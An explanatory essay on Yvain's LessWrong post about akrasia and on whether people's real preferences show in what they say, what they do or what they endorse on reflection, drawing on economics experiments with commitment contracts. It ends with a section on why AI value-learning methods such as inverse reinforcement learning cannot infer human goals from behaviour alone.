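# Yvain's "Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?" and the Question of What People Really Want

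## What did Yvain's post argue?

*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* is a short essay on what people want when they say one thing and do another. Scott Alexander, a blogger who then wrote as Yvain, published it on 8 August 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and its failures. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists 132 comments on it. Later writers linked to it, including one who was surveying what AI safety researchers had written about human values.

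Greek philosophers used the word akrasia for acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A student who believes she should be revising but spends the evening online is akratic. On the usual view, an alcoholic who swears off drink in the morning and is drunk by night is also akratic. Economists describe such cases by distinguishing a stated preference, which is what a person says and usually believes they want, from a revealed preference, which is what their choices suggest they want. The two usually agree, but in akrasia they conflict, and anyone who hopes to help the person, or just to do as the person wishes, has to decide which preference to go by.

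### Caplan's drunk

Yvain took his main case from the economist Bryan Caplan. Writing on Econlib (2007), Caplan imagined a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Suppose the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family. He still has good reason to hide it, because people judge a sinner more harshly if he doesn't repent. He can keep drinking whatever he says, but he gets some pity if he calls himself a fool and horrified looks if he admits he likes whiskey better than his wife and kids. His regret is then a signal, something a person says or does for its effect on what others think of him. Caplan concluded that much talk of self-control problems, perhaps most of it, comes from social desirability bias (the habit of giving answers that other people approve of) and not from real inner conflict.

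This argument is hard to dismiss because a drunk has the same incentive to say he wants to stop whether or not he really wants to, so his saying it tells a listener very little. Jeffrey Rae, a reader of Caplan's post, went further, arguing that the diagnosis of lost self-control rests entirely on self-report, and that the people reporting it benefit if others think they are sick rather than selfish. Commenters on Yvain's essay recalled a harsher argument of Caplan's, that if a gun to the head would make a person stop, then the person is able to stop. One of them replied that a man with a broken foot would also climb the stairs at gunpoint.

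Caplan also wanted a test. Some Yale academics were about to launch StickK, a company that lets users sign a contract with a goal and a stake they choose. Users who miss the goal forfeit the money to a charity, friends or family. If people who complain of weak wills mean it, they ought to want such a contract. Caplan predicted that StickK would remain niche.

In March 2014, again on Econlib, Caplan responded to the guest blogger James Schneider, who had argued that markets are bad at selling people less of something. A smoker might persuade his corner shop to charge him extra for cigarettes, but when a craving came he would buy them somewhere else. Caplan answered that a contract could solve this problem. The smoker could promise to pay $100 for every pack, wherever he bought it, or stake money on a weekly cheek swab. Caplan questioned how much a smoker who found the swab too much trouble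 really cared about quitting. To see whether people used such contracts, he looked at StickK, which was then advertising $17,143,845 "on the line" and 2,502,250 cigarettes not smoked. He called that impressive for a start-up but an abject failure by national standards. About 340 people smoking twenty a day would get through 2.5 million cigarettes in a year.

A reader offered Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members weigh themselves in front of one another, as a counterexample to the claim that nobody buys self-control. The objection is fair, though embarrassment at a meeting is a weaker incentive than the threat of forfeiting a stake.

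### Yvain's reply

The essay's immediate target was a comment by Bill on another LessWrong post from the day before. Bill wondered whether people who claim akrasia might be admitting that their real preferences, as revealed by their actions, don't match the preferences they want to signal. He added that a signal works better if the sender believes it. Yvain named this view the Cynic's Theory, which holds that the akratic person really wants to do what they do, and that their stated wish is a social signal. He called the rival view the Naive Theory, which holds that the akratic person really wants what they consciously say they want, but something unconscious overrides it. Yvain wrote that he had once found the Cynic's Theory plausible but had come to find it meaningless.

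Yvain first asks which part of the mind prefers the whiskey. It doesn't seem to be the conscious part. He had suffered from akrasia himself, and he had never caught himself thinking that he liked browsing Reddit better than studying but would trick everyone into respecting him as a student. He had also tried techniques against procrastination, some of which worked, without telling anyone. Dieters don't take out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or if they do, they feel guilty. If people were only trying to impress others, they should stop when nobody is watching. Yvain concedes in a footnote that he could be lying about all of this to look good, so the argument can only persuade readers who know the experience themselves or have caught someone else fighting akrasia in secret.

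Yvain explained how a signal can be sincere by saying that people who want to fool others begin by fooling themselves, which he called a classic finding of evolutionary psychology. Some writers describe the conscious mind as the brain's public relations officer. One commenter objected that this is a hypothesis, not a finding, that it is hard to test, and that introspection shows at most that lying is uncomfortable. The objection seems right, but it barely weakens Yvain's argument. He needs akratic people to believe what they say, and their private struggles are some evidence that they do, whether or not evolution is the reason.

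In both theories, the conscious mind determines the signal and the unconscious mind determines the action. On the Naive Theory, the drunk really wants to stop and his unconscious mind is hijacking his actions, while on the Cynic's Theory he really wants to drink and his conscious mind is hijacking his thoughts. Both theories describe the same mechanism, and Yvain concluded that they differ only in which preference they define as real and worthy of sympathy. A Naive theorist therefore looks for a way to stop the unconscious mind from interfering with what the drunk does, while a Cynic would like the conscious mind to stop sending false signals.

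Yvain was not surprised that the Cynic's Theory appeals mostly to economists. Purchases determine the economy, so an economist can reasonably ignore every other kind of preference. But he observed in a footnote that the word "revealed" is biased, because it implies that buying something clears away false beliefs about what one wants. One could describe the same purchase as a lapse without changing the facts of the transaction.

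Yvain illustrated the political consequences of the choice with the example of a wealthy liberal who belongs to many environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation. She can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV, and she is usually too lazy to sort her recycling. He didn't spell out the two readings, but a Naive theorist would see a sincere environmentalist with a weak will, whose stated politics should be taken at face value, while a Cynic would see a woman who likes her car and collects memberships for show. As a commenter noticed, though, the example is a poor one because her stated and revealed preferences may not conflict. One driver makes no noticeable difference to the environment, so a person can consistently keep her SUV and vote for a tax that would change everyone's behaviour at once.

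Yvain argued that the facts don't settle the matter, but he still put his support "squarely behind the Naive Theory". His reasons were that conscious minds are potentially rational, informed by morality and full of qualia (the felt qualities of experience), while unconscious minds are none of these things, "so who cares what they think?" These are reasons for valuing one side of a person over the other, which his argument allows. He gave them in two sentences, and the economist Robin Hanson, among others, objected to them at once. In a last footnote, Yvain suggested that the split between conscious and unconscious minds usually follows a difference between the goals of the person and the "goals" of the genome, or between what matters today and what mattered in the environment where humans evolved.

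### Where the equivalence fails

The argument that the theories are equivalent assumes that the akratic person believes his own signal, as he does in Bill's version. Caplan never granted this. His drunk knows that he prefers the bottle and won't admit it. If the drunk is lying, he has no conscious wish to stop that the Naive Theory could count as his real preference. The two theories then make different factual claims about what is going on in his head, so one of them must be wrong.

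Yvain remarked that he never consciously plots to look studious while preferring to browse. One reader, who should have been studying at the time, replied, "I do". This reader explained that they sometimes decide they can manage without the work and only keep up the expectation that they will do it. At other times they sincerely resolve to start, can't, and feel akrasia, "which is quite a different sensation". So the same person can fit Caplan's description at one time and Yvain's at another, and can feel the difference.

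People can also feign a weak will for unselfish reasons. Another commenter imagined a concentration camp guard who wants to kill as few people as possible and hides this firm preference by telling his superiors that he knows his duty but is easily distracted.

Yvain's equivalence therefore holds for people who are sincere, but not for everyone who says "I can't help it". How many of them are sincere is an empirical question. Private struggles are evidence on this, and Caplan's test might be too, because someone who is only pretending has no reason to pay for a device that would make him keep his word.

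### What commitment devices can show

Yvain rejected the test in his first footnote. He did not see why low interest in StickK should favour the Cynic, unless the mental balance of power is different for the decision to use StickK than for other decisions. If the unconscious mind overrides a person's conscious wish to stop drinking, it should also override his wish to sign up for StickK.

But there is a fairly good reason to think the balance does differ. A commenter on the essay described procrastination as wanting to have done the homework while not wanting to be doing it. This is an example of what economists call present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs or pleasures. A contract about next week's drinking doesn't require giving up a drink now, so the drinker is more likely to act on the wish to stop.

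Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, ran the test on men similar to Caplan's drunk. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who typically had three to nine standard drinks a day, visited an office each evening and took a breathalyser test. Schilbach let one randomly selected group choose how to earn money for the coming week. One option paid 60 rupees for a visit with alcohol in the blood and 120 for a sober visit. The other paid a flat sum whatever the reading. When the flat sum was 120 rupees, the sobriety deal could pay less but never more, yet about half the men took it. When the flat sum was 150, about a third still took it. These men gave up at least 30 rupees a day, around a tenth of their daily income, for a reason to stay sober. The men chose three times, and the share taking the deal did not fall as they learned what it cost them.

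Men who were sober when they chose were considerably more likely to pick the sobriety deal. This fits the shifting balance of power in Yvain's footnote, although Schilbach notes that the incentives may simply have worked better for men who tended to arrive sober.

Some of the results also fit the Cynic's view. The incentives raised the share of men arriving sober by 13 percentage points, but total drinking hardly changed, because the men mostly put off their drinking until later in the day. Schilbach also could not rule out that some of them chose the deal to please the surveyors. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because 30 rupees is a lot for a man who earns about 300 a day to give up week after week to please a stranger.

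A second experiment found inner conflict in people whose behaviour shows no sign of it. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave 120 subjects at New York University a deliberately dull job. For 45 minutes they watched a four-digit number that changed every second. They were prompted five times to report it, earning $2 for each correct answer. The temptation was to read a true story, the most entertaining of those the people in the room had just written about their own lives. Anyone who read it lost the pay for one of the five prompts.

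Before the task, subjects ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, certain access, or freedom to decide during the task. The design rests on a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, in which each option x has two values, u(x) for how much a person wants it when nothing else is on offer and v(x) for how tempting it is. A set of options A is then worth

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

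with both maxima taken over the options in A. Suppose an apple has u = 5 and v = 0, and a brownie has u = 2 and v = 2. The apple alone is worth 5 and the brownie alone 2. With both on the table the person takes the apple, since 5 beats 4, but pays 2 for resisting the brownie, so the pair is worth only 3. Such a person would like someone to take the brownie away even though she isn't going to eat it.

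By their rankings, 36 percent of Toussaert's subjects had this pattern. On a stricter count, which also required them to give up a little money or time for their preferred arrangement, 23 percent did. A lottery then let many subjects choose whether to read the story, regardless of their ranking. Of the 27 people in the 36 percent who got this choice, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other subjects. An observer who saw only that final choice would conclude that 26 people had no interest in the story, when they had asked to have it put out of reach. The result counts against the idea that talk of temptation is mostly for show, since subjects could not tell who in the room had read the story. It is not evidence about akrasia proper, because these people resisted the temptation.

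Elsewhere, demand for commitment is often as low as Caplan expected. In the earlier studies that Schilbach collects, 11 percent of a group of Philippine smokers accepted a commitment contract, and only 23 percent of StickK users did. In one laboratory experiment, 59 percent of students wanted to restrict their future choices when doing so was free, but only 9 percent did when it cost 25 cents.

Low demand for commitment contracts doesn't necessarily mean that people are insincere about wanting to change. Michael Sullivan, a reader of Caplan's first post, pointed out that someone who truly wants to change already has an incentive that isn't working, and a contract only makes the incentive bigger. If the bigger incentive also fails, he loses money. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment in which low-income savers set their own penalties for missing a savings plan, 55 percent defaulted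 and lost money. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, modelled the decision and found that the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh the benefits people see in it.

Uncertainty about the future is a large part of the reason, as a simple case from *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) shows. Suppose a visit to the gym brings a later benefit b and an immediate inconvenience c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A woman knows that when the day comes she will count the benefit at only a fraction β of its worth. She expects to go when c is below βb, though she would like to go whenever c is below b. A contract that forces her to go every time adds the visits she would otherwise miss when c is between βb and b, but it also makes her go when c is above b and she would do better to stay at home. The expected gain is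 (b − βb)²/2 and the expected loss is (1 − b)²/2, so the contract is worth having only if b(2 − β) is at least 1. With β at 0.8, she should refuse it if she has a good reason to stay at home more than one day in six, even though she really does undervalue the benefit on the day.

High demand isn't reliable evidence either. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. Depending on the target, between 32 and 64 percent accepted the condition. When the researchers instead offered $80 only for coming fewer times than the target, 27 to 34 percent accepted. About half of those who signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less, which makes no sense as a strategy for self-control. Some people apparently misjudge such offers or just like saying yes. Fewer members wanted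 the contracts for exercising more when the researchers told them their actual past attendance and that people at this gym tend to overestimate their attendance. If accepting a contract reliably showed a sincere and self-aware wish to change, this information should have increased demand.

So neither StickK's small sales nor a signed contract alone can tell us whether people who regret their habits are sincere. Schilbach's drivers come closest to clear evidence of sincerity, because they paid repeatedly and knew from experience what they were buying. But even they don't decide between Yvain's two theories, since buying a contract is a choice too and so also reveals a preference. A driver who gives up 30 rupees this evening for a reason to be sober tomorrow may still be drinking by noon. For an economist who counts only choices, both acts reveal preferences, and nothing in the behaviour shows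 which preference is the real one. Researchers later proved a general version of this problem for machines that infer goals from behaviour.

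## Is the conscious mind's preference the real one?

Behaviour can't show which preference is the real one, so Yvain's support for the Naive Theory depended on his reasons for valuing the conscious mind above the rest of a person. Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, disputed those reasons in the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, and the two argued there at some length.

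### Hanson's compromise

Hanson objected that Yvain had linked him to something like the Cynic's Theory. He said he had never argued that the unconscious is right and the conscious wrong. He wanted the conflicting parts of a person to compromise and make peace. He had recently suggested this to several people at a meetup, and all of them preferred "vigilant internal war". Yvain apologised and corrected the post.

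Hanson explains his position in *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, which develops the comparison between the conscious mind and a company's public relations department. The department tells a high-minded story about why the company acts as it does. It can sometimes warn the boss that a plan would look bad, but profit mostly drives what the company does. People who notice the same gap in themselves can either start living up to their ideals or admit that they care less about them than they thought. Hanson wrote that most people try to live up to them, but mostly add a few more layers of self-deception. He guessed that a mind forced to be more honest would admit to low motives more often than it would switch to high ones, because admitting is easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, objected that he could accept all this about the causes of his actions and still keep the ideals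 he had chosen, a decision he said he now needed to enforce.

One commenter on Yvain's essay also saw no need to choose between the two theories, since either the conscious or the unconscious goal can be the better one. A student in the same thread described a case where the unconscious goal was better. Three days before an exam, the student planned to stay in and study, and had changed their Facebook password to a random one and mailed it to their future self. A friend phoned, and the student went out and still aced the exam. Staying in would have meant missing a night out for no benefit. The student added that such cases were much rarer than afternoons wasted online, when the conscious preference had been right.

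### Who is the witness?

Hanson also asked why unconscious minds couldn't be rational, moral or full of experience, and why those features should matter so much. He thought Yvain's footnote assumed the answer by assigning conscious goals to the person and unconscious goals to the genome.

Yvain admitted that he had thought the point too obvious to argue. He now defined his conscious self as the part of his mind that produces his verbal stream of thought and controls what he believes he would do with infinite willpower. His unconscious self was whatever stopped him from always doing what he believed he would do. By this definition the unconscious has no experiences, because any it had would be part of the conscious mind. It therefore can't be happy or unhappy in any way that matters to him, and he thought it deserved no more moral consideration than a rock.

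Yvain drew his evidence that the unconscious is also irrational from his own life. He was convinced that ghosts don't exist, but he would still flee a haunted mansion or sleep with the lights on. He knew that the worst a girl could do was say no, but something still kept him from asking her out. He doubted that fleeing mansions was an ultimate goal. He thought it more likely that evolution gave people a tendency to avoid danger and loss of status, which persists even where there is no longer any danger. He saw similar faults in his moral reflexes, which put the life of a photogenic American above that of a starving Ethiopian. He also has obsessive-compulsive disorder, so he sometimes feels that he must close a door eighty-two times or be uncomfortable for the rest of the day. He blamed miswired circuits in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and asked why he should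 give them the respect he gives a full human being. His other unconscious urges seemed to him more like this one than like anything rational.

Hanson summed up the case unkindly, saying that Yvain thought his conscious mind was more rational and more moral, and that his evidence was his conscious mind's own opinion. Yvain answered that one can phrase any argument that way. Someone who thinks creationists are wrong about evolution is also relying on his own opinion, but he has reasons for it. If we could reject reasons just because a conscious mind gave them, we couldn't judge anything.

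Yvain is right about this, but Hanson had another objection that is harder to answer. Showing that one system is better than another requires comparing them, and Yvain had mostly listed the failures of the unconscious. Other commenters pointed out that conscious minds make the same kinds of mistake, and that unconscious processing does a lot of skilled work, such as reading the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots. Yvain himself added chess and grammar to the list. He compared the unconscious to honeybees, which perform very complicated tasks without human intelligence. He didn't think this skill gave it moral status because, as he put it, "I feel my lust, but my lust itself doesn't feel anything."

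That remark weakens his argument from experience. If Yvain feels his lust, then the drunk feels his craving, and he enjoys the whiskey as consciously as he later regrets it. Experience then supports both the craving and the wish to stop, so it can't favour the wish to stop. The haunted house example doesn't help much with the drunk either, because the fear of ghosts depends on a false sense of danger, whereas a man can want a drink without being wrong about what it will do for him. The compulsion is an extreme case, and Yvain admitted when he introduced it that it might bias him.

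Yvain usefully asked whether Hanson was claiming that Yvain had a moral duty to respect his unconscious preferences, as he would another person's, or only that inner peace would benefit his conscious mind. Hanson didn't say which he meant. Someone who gives unconscious wishes no weight could still compromise with them for the sake of inner peace, and Yvain didn't object to that kind of compromise.

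### Wanting to want

A commenter called pjeby rejected both theories, arguing that people have only one system of preferences. The drunk prefers to drink, and he also prefers that nobody think he does. Saying and doing are both behaviour, and saying one thing while doing another may be the best compromise his brain has found by trial and error. Pjeby thought the "unconscious mind" was just whatever a person isn't paying attention to at the moment, rather than a mind.

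Yvain replied with a distinction he credited to Patri Friedman, between wanting something and wanting to want it. He agreed that people really want to do whatever they do without duress, but said they don't want to want all of it. With infinite willpower, they would do some things more and others less. He used "conscious" for the things he wanted to want and would do more, and "unconscious" for the things he didn't want to want and would do less.

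With this change, we no longer have to suppose that the drunk has two minds, one for each preference. He has two wants and approves of one of them. Approval that comes after thinking the matter over is called reflective endorsement, and it is a third candidate for the real preference, alongside what people say they want and what they do. It often matches the stated preference, which is probably why Yvain treated the two as the same thing in 2009.

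pjeby still thought the categories were unnatural. People notice the behaviour that causes them trouble and overlook what they get out of it, much as a programmer's clients ask for particular features without explaining what they need them for. A man who says he doesn't want to drink may still want something that drinking gives him, perhaps an hour without worry. pjeby's advice was to find out what that is and look for another way to get it.

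Infinite willpower is also an imperfect test of what someone endorses, since a person who had it would carry out a bad plan as reliably as a good one. The student with the locked Facebook account would have spent the evening studying for no benefit. In *Beware Commitment*, Hanson doubts that people want their ideals to have that much control. He distinguishes "far" thinking, which is abstract and suits distant matters, from "near" thinking, which is about concrete things close at hand. People talk as if they want far thinking to guide their decisions, but they are reluctant to sign contracts that would hold them to it, even to lose weight. Hanson infers from this that they usually act to keep near thinking in control. But uncertainty about the future can also explain the reluctance, and some of the Chennai rickshaw drivers paid to give their better intentions more power.

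### Urges without preferences

Yvain returned to the dispute in a July 2011 series of LessWrong posts about whether people have goals at all. He still refused to negotiate with the unconscious, but half-jokingly granted Hanson's point about the witness, writing that his thoughts and the words he was typing were "allied with the conscious faction of my mind" and that they intended to respect the alliance.

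His new argument was that the unconscious can't be negotiated with. A tornado can't agree to spare real villages in exchange for fake ones to destroy, and it never wanted to destroy villages in the first place. Yvain now thought of the unconscious as a process that seeks reward and avoids punishment, and such a process can't keep a bargain either. He didn't recommend suppressing every urge, but his reason was practical rather than fairness to the unconscious. Similarly, foresters allow controlled burns because unburnt fuel makes the next wildfire worse.

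To separate preferences from mere urges, Yvain used an imaginary robot whose simple program makes it shoot a laser at anything blue. Observers conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue, but it won't shoot a projector that is producing blue holograms. Something with a real preference would keep steering towards the same result when the circumstances changed. The robot doesn't, and Yvain argued that a dieter's craving for a cookie doesn't either. He called the craving ego-dystonic, which describes a desire that a person experiences as an intrusion. His contrasting case was little Timmy's wish to become an astronaut, which is ego-syntonic, meaning that Timmy accepts it as his own. Yvain put both desires through the same three tests:

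| Test | The dieter and the cookie | Timmy and the astronaut job |
|---|---|---|
| A button would deliver the thing at once | Feels no urge to press it and have a cookie teleported into his stomach | Presses it |
| A button would remove the desire | Presses it without hesitation | Avoids it, because then he wouldn't become an astronaut |
| A distraction makes him miss his chance | Isn't upset later | Is angry later |

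A commenter objected that Yvain was underestimating unwelcome desires. Someone who wants heroin invents new ways to get it rather than just repeating what has worked before, so they steer towards the same result even when circumstances change. An addict would also surely press the button that delivered the drug. Another commenter defended the second test, arguing that a person who wanted peace on earth would refuse to have the wish removed, while a person who "wanted" heroin could press a button to remove the desire and consider the problem solved.

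But even the second test has exceptions. One reader hated procrastinating but shied away from techniques against it "out of fear they might actually work", and another had the same experience. Both were reluctant to lose a desire they didn't want, just as Timmy was reluctant to lose his ambition. Yvain seems to have replied in the thread, conceding that "my model is too simplistic" and promising to think about it more.

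People can also refuse to press a button that would give them the desires they say they want. In the 2009 thread, a commenter recalled a meetup question about whether you would change yourself to enjoy working hard to improve the world more than you enjoy your present pleasures. The commenter's first reaction was to flinch, partly because they felt the change would make them less of a real person.

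The tests therefore don't show that urges lack goals. At best, the second shows which desires a person would keep if they could choose, so it tests endorsement. It also doesn't answer Hanson's worry, because when we imagine the dieter calmly pressing the button, we have already assumed that the craving doesn't count in the decision.

Readers also questioned the boundary between the two kinds of desire. One said that the desire to read TV Tropes, an absorbing website, is unwelcome the night before a job interview but welcome the night after. Many desires are unwelcome only because there is something more important to do. Another reader argued that a person's unconscious often reflects their ethics more accurately than their conscious mind does. When a philosopher shows people that their moral theory recommends a huge population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, happier one, they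 recoil, and often change the theory to fit that reaction. A reply, again apparently by Yvain, agreed that "ego syntonic" and "ego dystonic" were probably better terms than "conscious" and "unconscious".

### Bob's prison sentences

Yvain gave his considered answer later in the series, in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*. He imagines asking Bob what punishment would be fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years. After Bob has forgotten the question, someone asks him about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and he says five years. He gives the same answers when asked again much later. When he sees both answers together, he could insist that poor people deserve harsher penalties, but he is more likely to say that he must have been prejudiced and give the bigger theft the longer sentence.

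An equation could predict Bob's original answers from the thief's net worth, the amount stolen, how recently Bob has eaten and whether his local team has won the pennant. An economist might call this equation Bob's preference. Yvain was reluctant to, because Bob would be horrified to see it and would choose brain surgery to get rid of it. He preferred to say that Bob has several tendencies, one to answer ten years, another to answer five, and others towards fairness, compassion and consistency. When they conflict, Bob can revise the ones he endorses less to fit the ones he endorses more. He reaches reflective equilibrium when they all fit together. Yvain concluded that a tendency that has reached this point is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get".

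Consistency doesn't automatically take priority over a person's other tendencies. The usual argument for it is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a man thinks a coin has a two-in-three chance of landing heads and also a two-in-three chance of landing tails. By his own figures, winning $1 on heads and losing $2 on tails is a fair bet, and so is winning $1 on tails and losing $2 on heads. If he takes both bets, he loses a dollar however the coin lands. But as Yvain noticed, the man can refuse to bet, and people often do. Yvain treated consistency as one more tendency, which people strongly endorse but which could still give way.

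He also suspected that people endorse consistency because it is socially useful. A police chief who jailed one thief and released another for being his friend wouldn't keep his job for long. If people endorse some tendencies partly out of concern for their reputation, then preferences that survive reflection may still be partly for show, which would support part of the Cynic's case.

One reader defended Bob by suggesting that he pictures the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet. On reflection, Bob could then keep a longer sentence for the homeless man because violence is worse than fraud. So Bob can notice that his answers are inconsistent without knowing which one to change. Another reader asked about someone who slaps himself whenever he sees red, decides that he shouldn't, and can't stop. It would be odd to say that this man prefers the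 slapping, and Yvain's account doesn't imply that he does. Yvain accepted that reaching equilibrium won't automatically change what a person does. The equilibrium gives the man a goal, which he may have to reach indirectly.

The 2009 verdict still holds for the drunk who thinks it over and still wants to stop, and the strength of his craving doesn't count in its favour. But a preference no longer counts as real just because it is conscious. Bob gave both of his first answers consciously and sincerely, and they still didn't count as what he really wanted. In 2009 Yvain would have sided with the student's conscious plan to study, while the later view favours the night out, which the student approved of on reflection. Yvain also gave up the idea that a real preference always exists. He told a reader that he didn't think there were true preferences, and that someone who eats at six every day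 may say he prefers to eat at six, but no stable preference causes him to do it. Bob, similarly, has no single view of what a thief deserves until he sees his two numbers side by side.

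## Can an AI learn what people want from what they do?

Bob could compare his two answers and change one. A computer system that acts for someone often has only a record of what that person has said and done. In value learning, an AI system uses such evidence to learn what people want, instead of having programmers specify it. One of the main methods is inverse reinforcement learning.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function that scores outcomes. The system then learns a policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for the reward function behind it. For example, given recordings of an expert parking a car, an algorithm might infer how much the driver cares about keeping clear of other cars. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers who think the method is promising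 for AI safety, point out that almost any record of human behaviour could serve as data.

An algorithm that infers people's goals from their actions needs a rule connecting the two. The usual rule is that people mostly choose what is best for them but sometimes make random mistakes. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(αU), where U is how much the action is worth to the person and α is how reliably they pick the better option. When α is zero they choose at random, and as α grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

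But akratic people make the same mistake repeatedly. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R that the algorithm has to estimate. A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never, since she gains nothing by waiting. After six days of delay, an algorithm that allows only for random mistakes gives a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she writes it on the ninth day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the algorithm can now explain her behaviour only as mostly random. Until then, its estimate matched the Cynic's Theory, on which akratic people really want what they do, but only because it assumed that mistakes are random, not because anyone had argued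 for the theory.

### Any goal fits

Could an algorithm learn people's mistakes and their goals together, from behaviour alone? Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't. They model a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p is the procedure, sound or flawed, that turns R into actions. If π is the person's policy, a pair explains the person when

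p(R) = π.

They suppose that the algorithm already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help. Even then, for any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One example is the planner that produces π whatever reward it is given.

No one would accept that planner as a description of a human being, but preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out other absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Some of the shortest programs describe a person who wants nothing and runs through a fixed routine, or one who wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Either description takes only a little more code than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that program, because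 it has to reproduce the same behaviour.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of what they want would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer, because they have no formal definition of one. They say such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

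They need no such conjecture to show that goals can be turned upside down. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward whatever p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

So whenever (p, R) explains someone's behaviour, (−p, −R) explains it equally well with every goal reversed. On the reversed account, the person hates everything they seem to love and is very bad at avoiding it. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two accounts.

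Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time, and found that these don't help either. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd people above, but not the reversed pair, whose two parts are as complex as the originals.

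### The student's record

A small example shows what this means for akrasia. A student can browse the web for a reward of 3 at once, or study for a reward of 8 three days later. The student values a reward r that is D days away at r/(1 + D). When the time comes, browsing is worth 3 and studying 8/4 = 2, so the student browses. Ten days earlier, browsing was worth 3/11, or about 0.27, and studying 8/14, or about 0.57, so the student planned to study and said so.

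Now imagine a student with no such weakness, who values browsing at 3 and studying at only 1 but enjoys the approval that comes from announcing a plan to study. This student also announces the plan and then browses. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss Yvain, but his two theories fit their scheme as two ways of dividing the same record into a planner and a reward. Reversing the goals gives one more:

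| Explanation | What the student wants | How the student plans | Ten days before | When the time comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Theory | Browsing 3 now, studying 8 in three days | Picks the highest discounted value | 0.27 against 0.57: plans to study | 3 against 2: browses |
| Cynic's Theory | Browsing 3, studying 1, approval for announcing a plan to study | Picks the highest value | Announces a plan to study | 3 against 1: browses |
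| Goals reversed | Browsing −3 now, studying −8 in three days | Picks the lowest discounted value | −0.27 against −0.57: plans to study | −3 against −2: browses |

More data can rule out some explanations of the student's behaviour, but not all of them. If the student secretly paid for software that blocks the web, a desire for approval could hardly be the reason. But a determined Cynic can add a taste for buying such software to the student's reward function, and the new pair fits the data again. To rule this out, we have to assume that people don't want blocking software for its own sake, which is surely true but isn't something we learned from the student's behaviour.

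Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that an algorithm can match a human expert by copying the expert, and more accurate predictions of the expert's actions always help with that. To do better than the expert, it has to identify which of those actions were mistakes, and even a perfect prediction includes the mistakes without labeling them. Christiano thinks simple assumptions about human error may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

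### Assumptions that could decide

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, would be enough to infer what people want. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that letting a social security number affect a price is a mistake rather than a preference. Akrasia is a harder case, because Caplan and Yvain considered the same drunk and disagreed about which part of his behaviour was the mistake.

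One option is to build a specific weakness into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds in hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts. The student's rule is the case where k is 1. The paper's algorithm allows for people who don't discount, people who discount but don't expect to, and people who foresee their own lapses. It estimates the person's goals, beliefs and type together.

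In one of their scenarios, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop near the end and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. Her behavior fits someone who preferred the café from a distance but gave in when the donuts were near. Another woman with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers showed such routes to 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the café twice, and these people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. People without that background were more likely to suggest, for example, that the diner hadn't known about the closer branch.

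The algorithm can also disagree with a simple count of choices. When someone went to the donut shop twice and the café once, it gave a 59 percent probability that they preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed. Neither figure is far above half, but the agreement suggests that the algorithm's assumptions resemble ordinary people's. It doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues treat discounting as part of the planner, so what a person really wants is whatever they would choose without it. For the student, that means studying, which has a value of 8 against 3 for the alternative. Someone else could treat the discounting as part of the reward and say that the student cares less about things further in the future.

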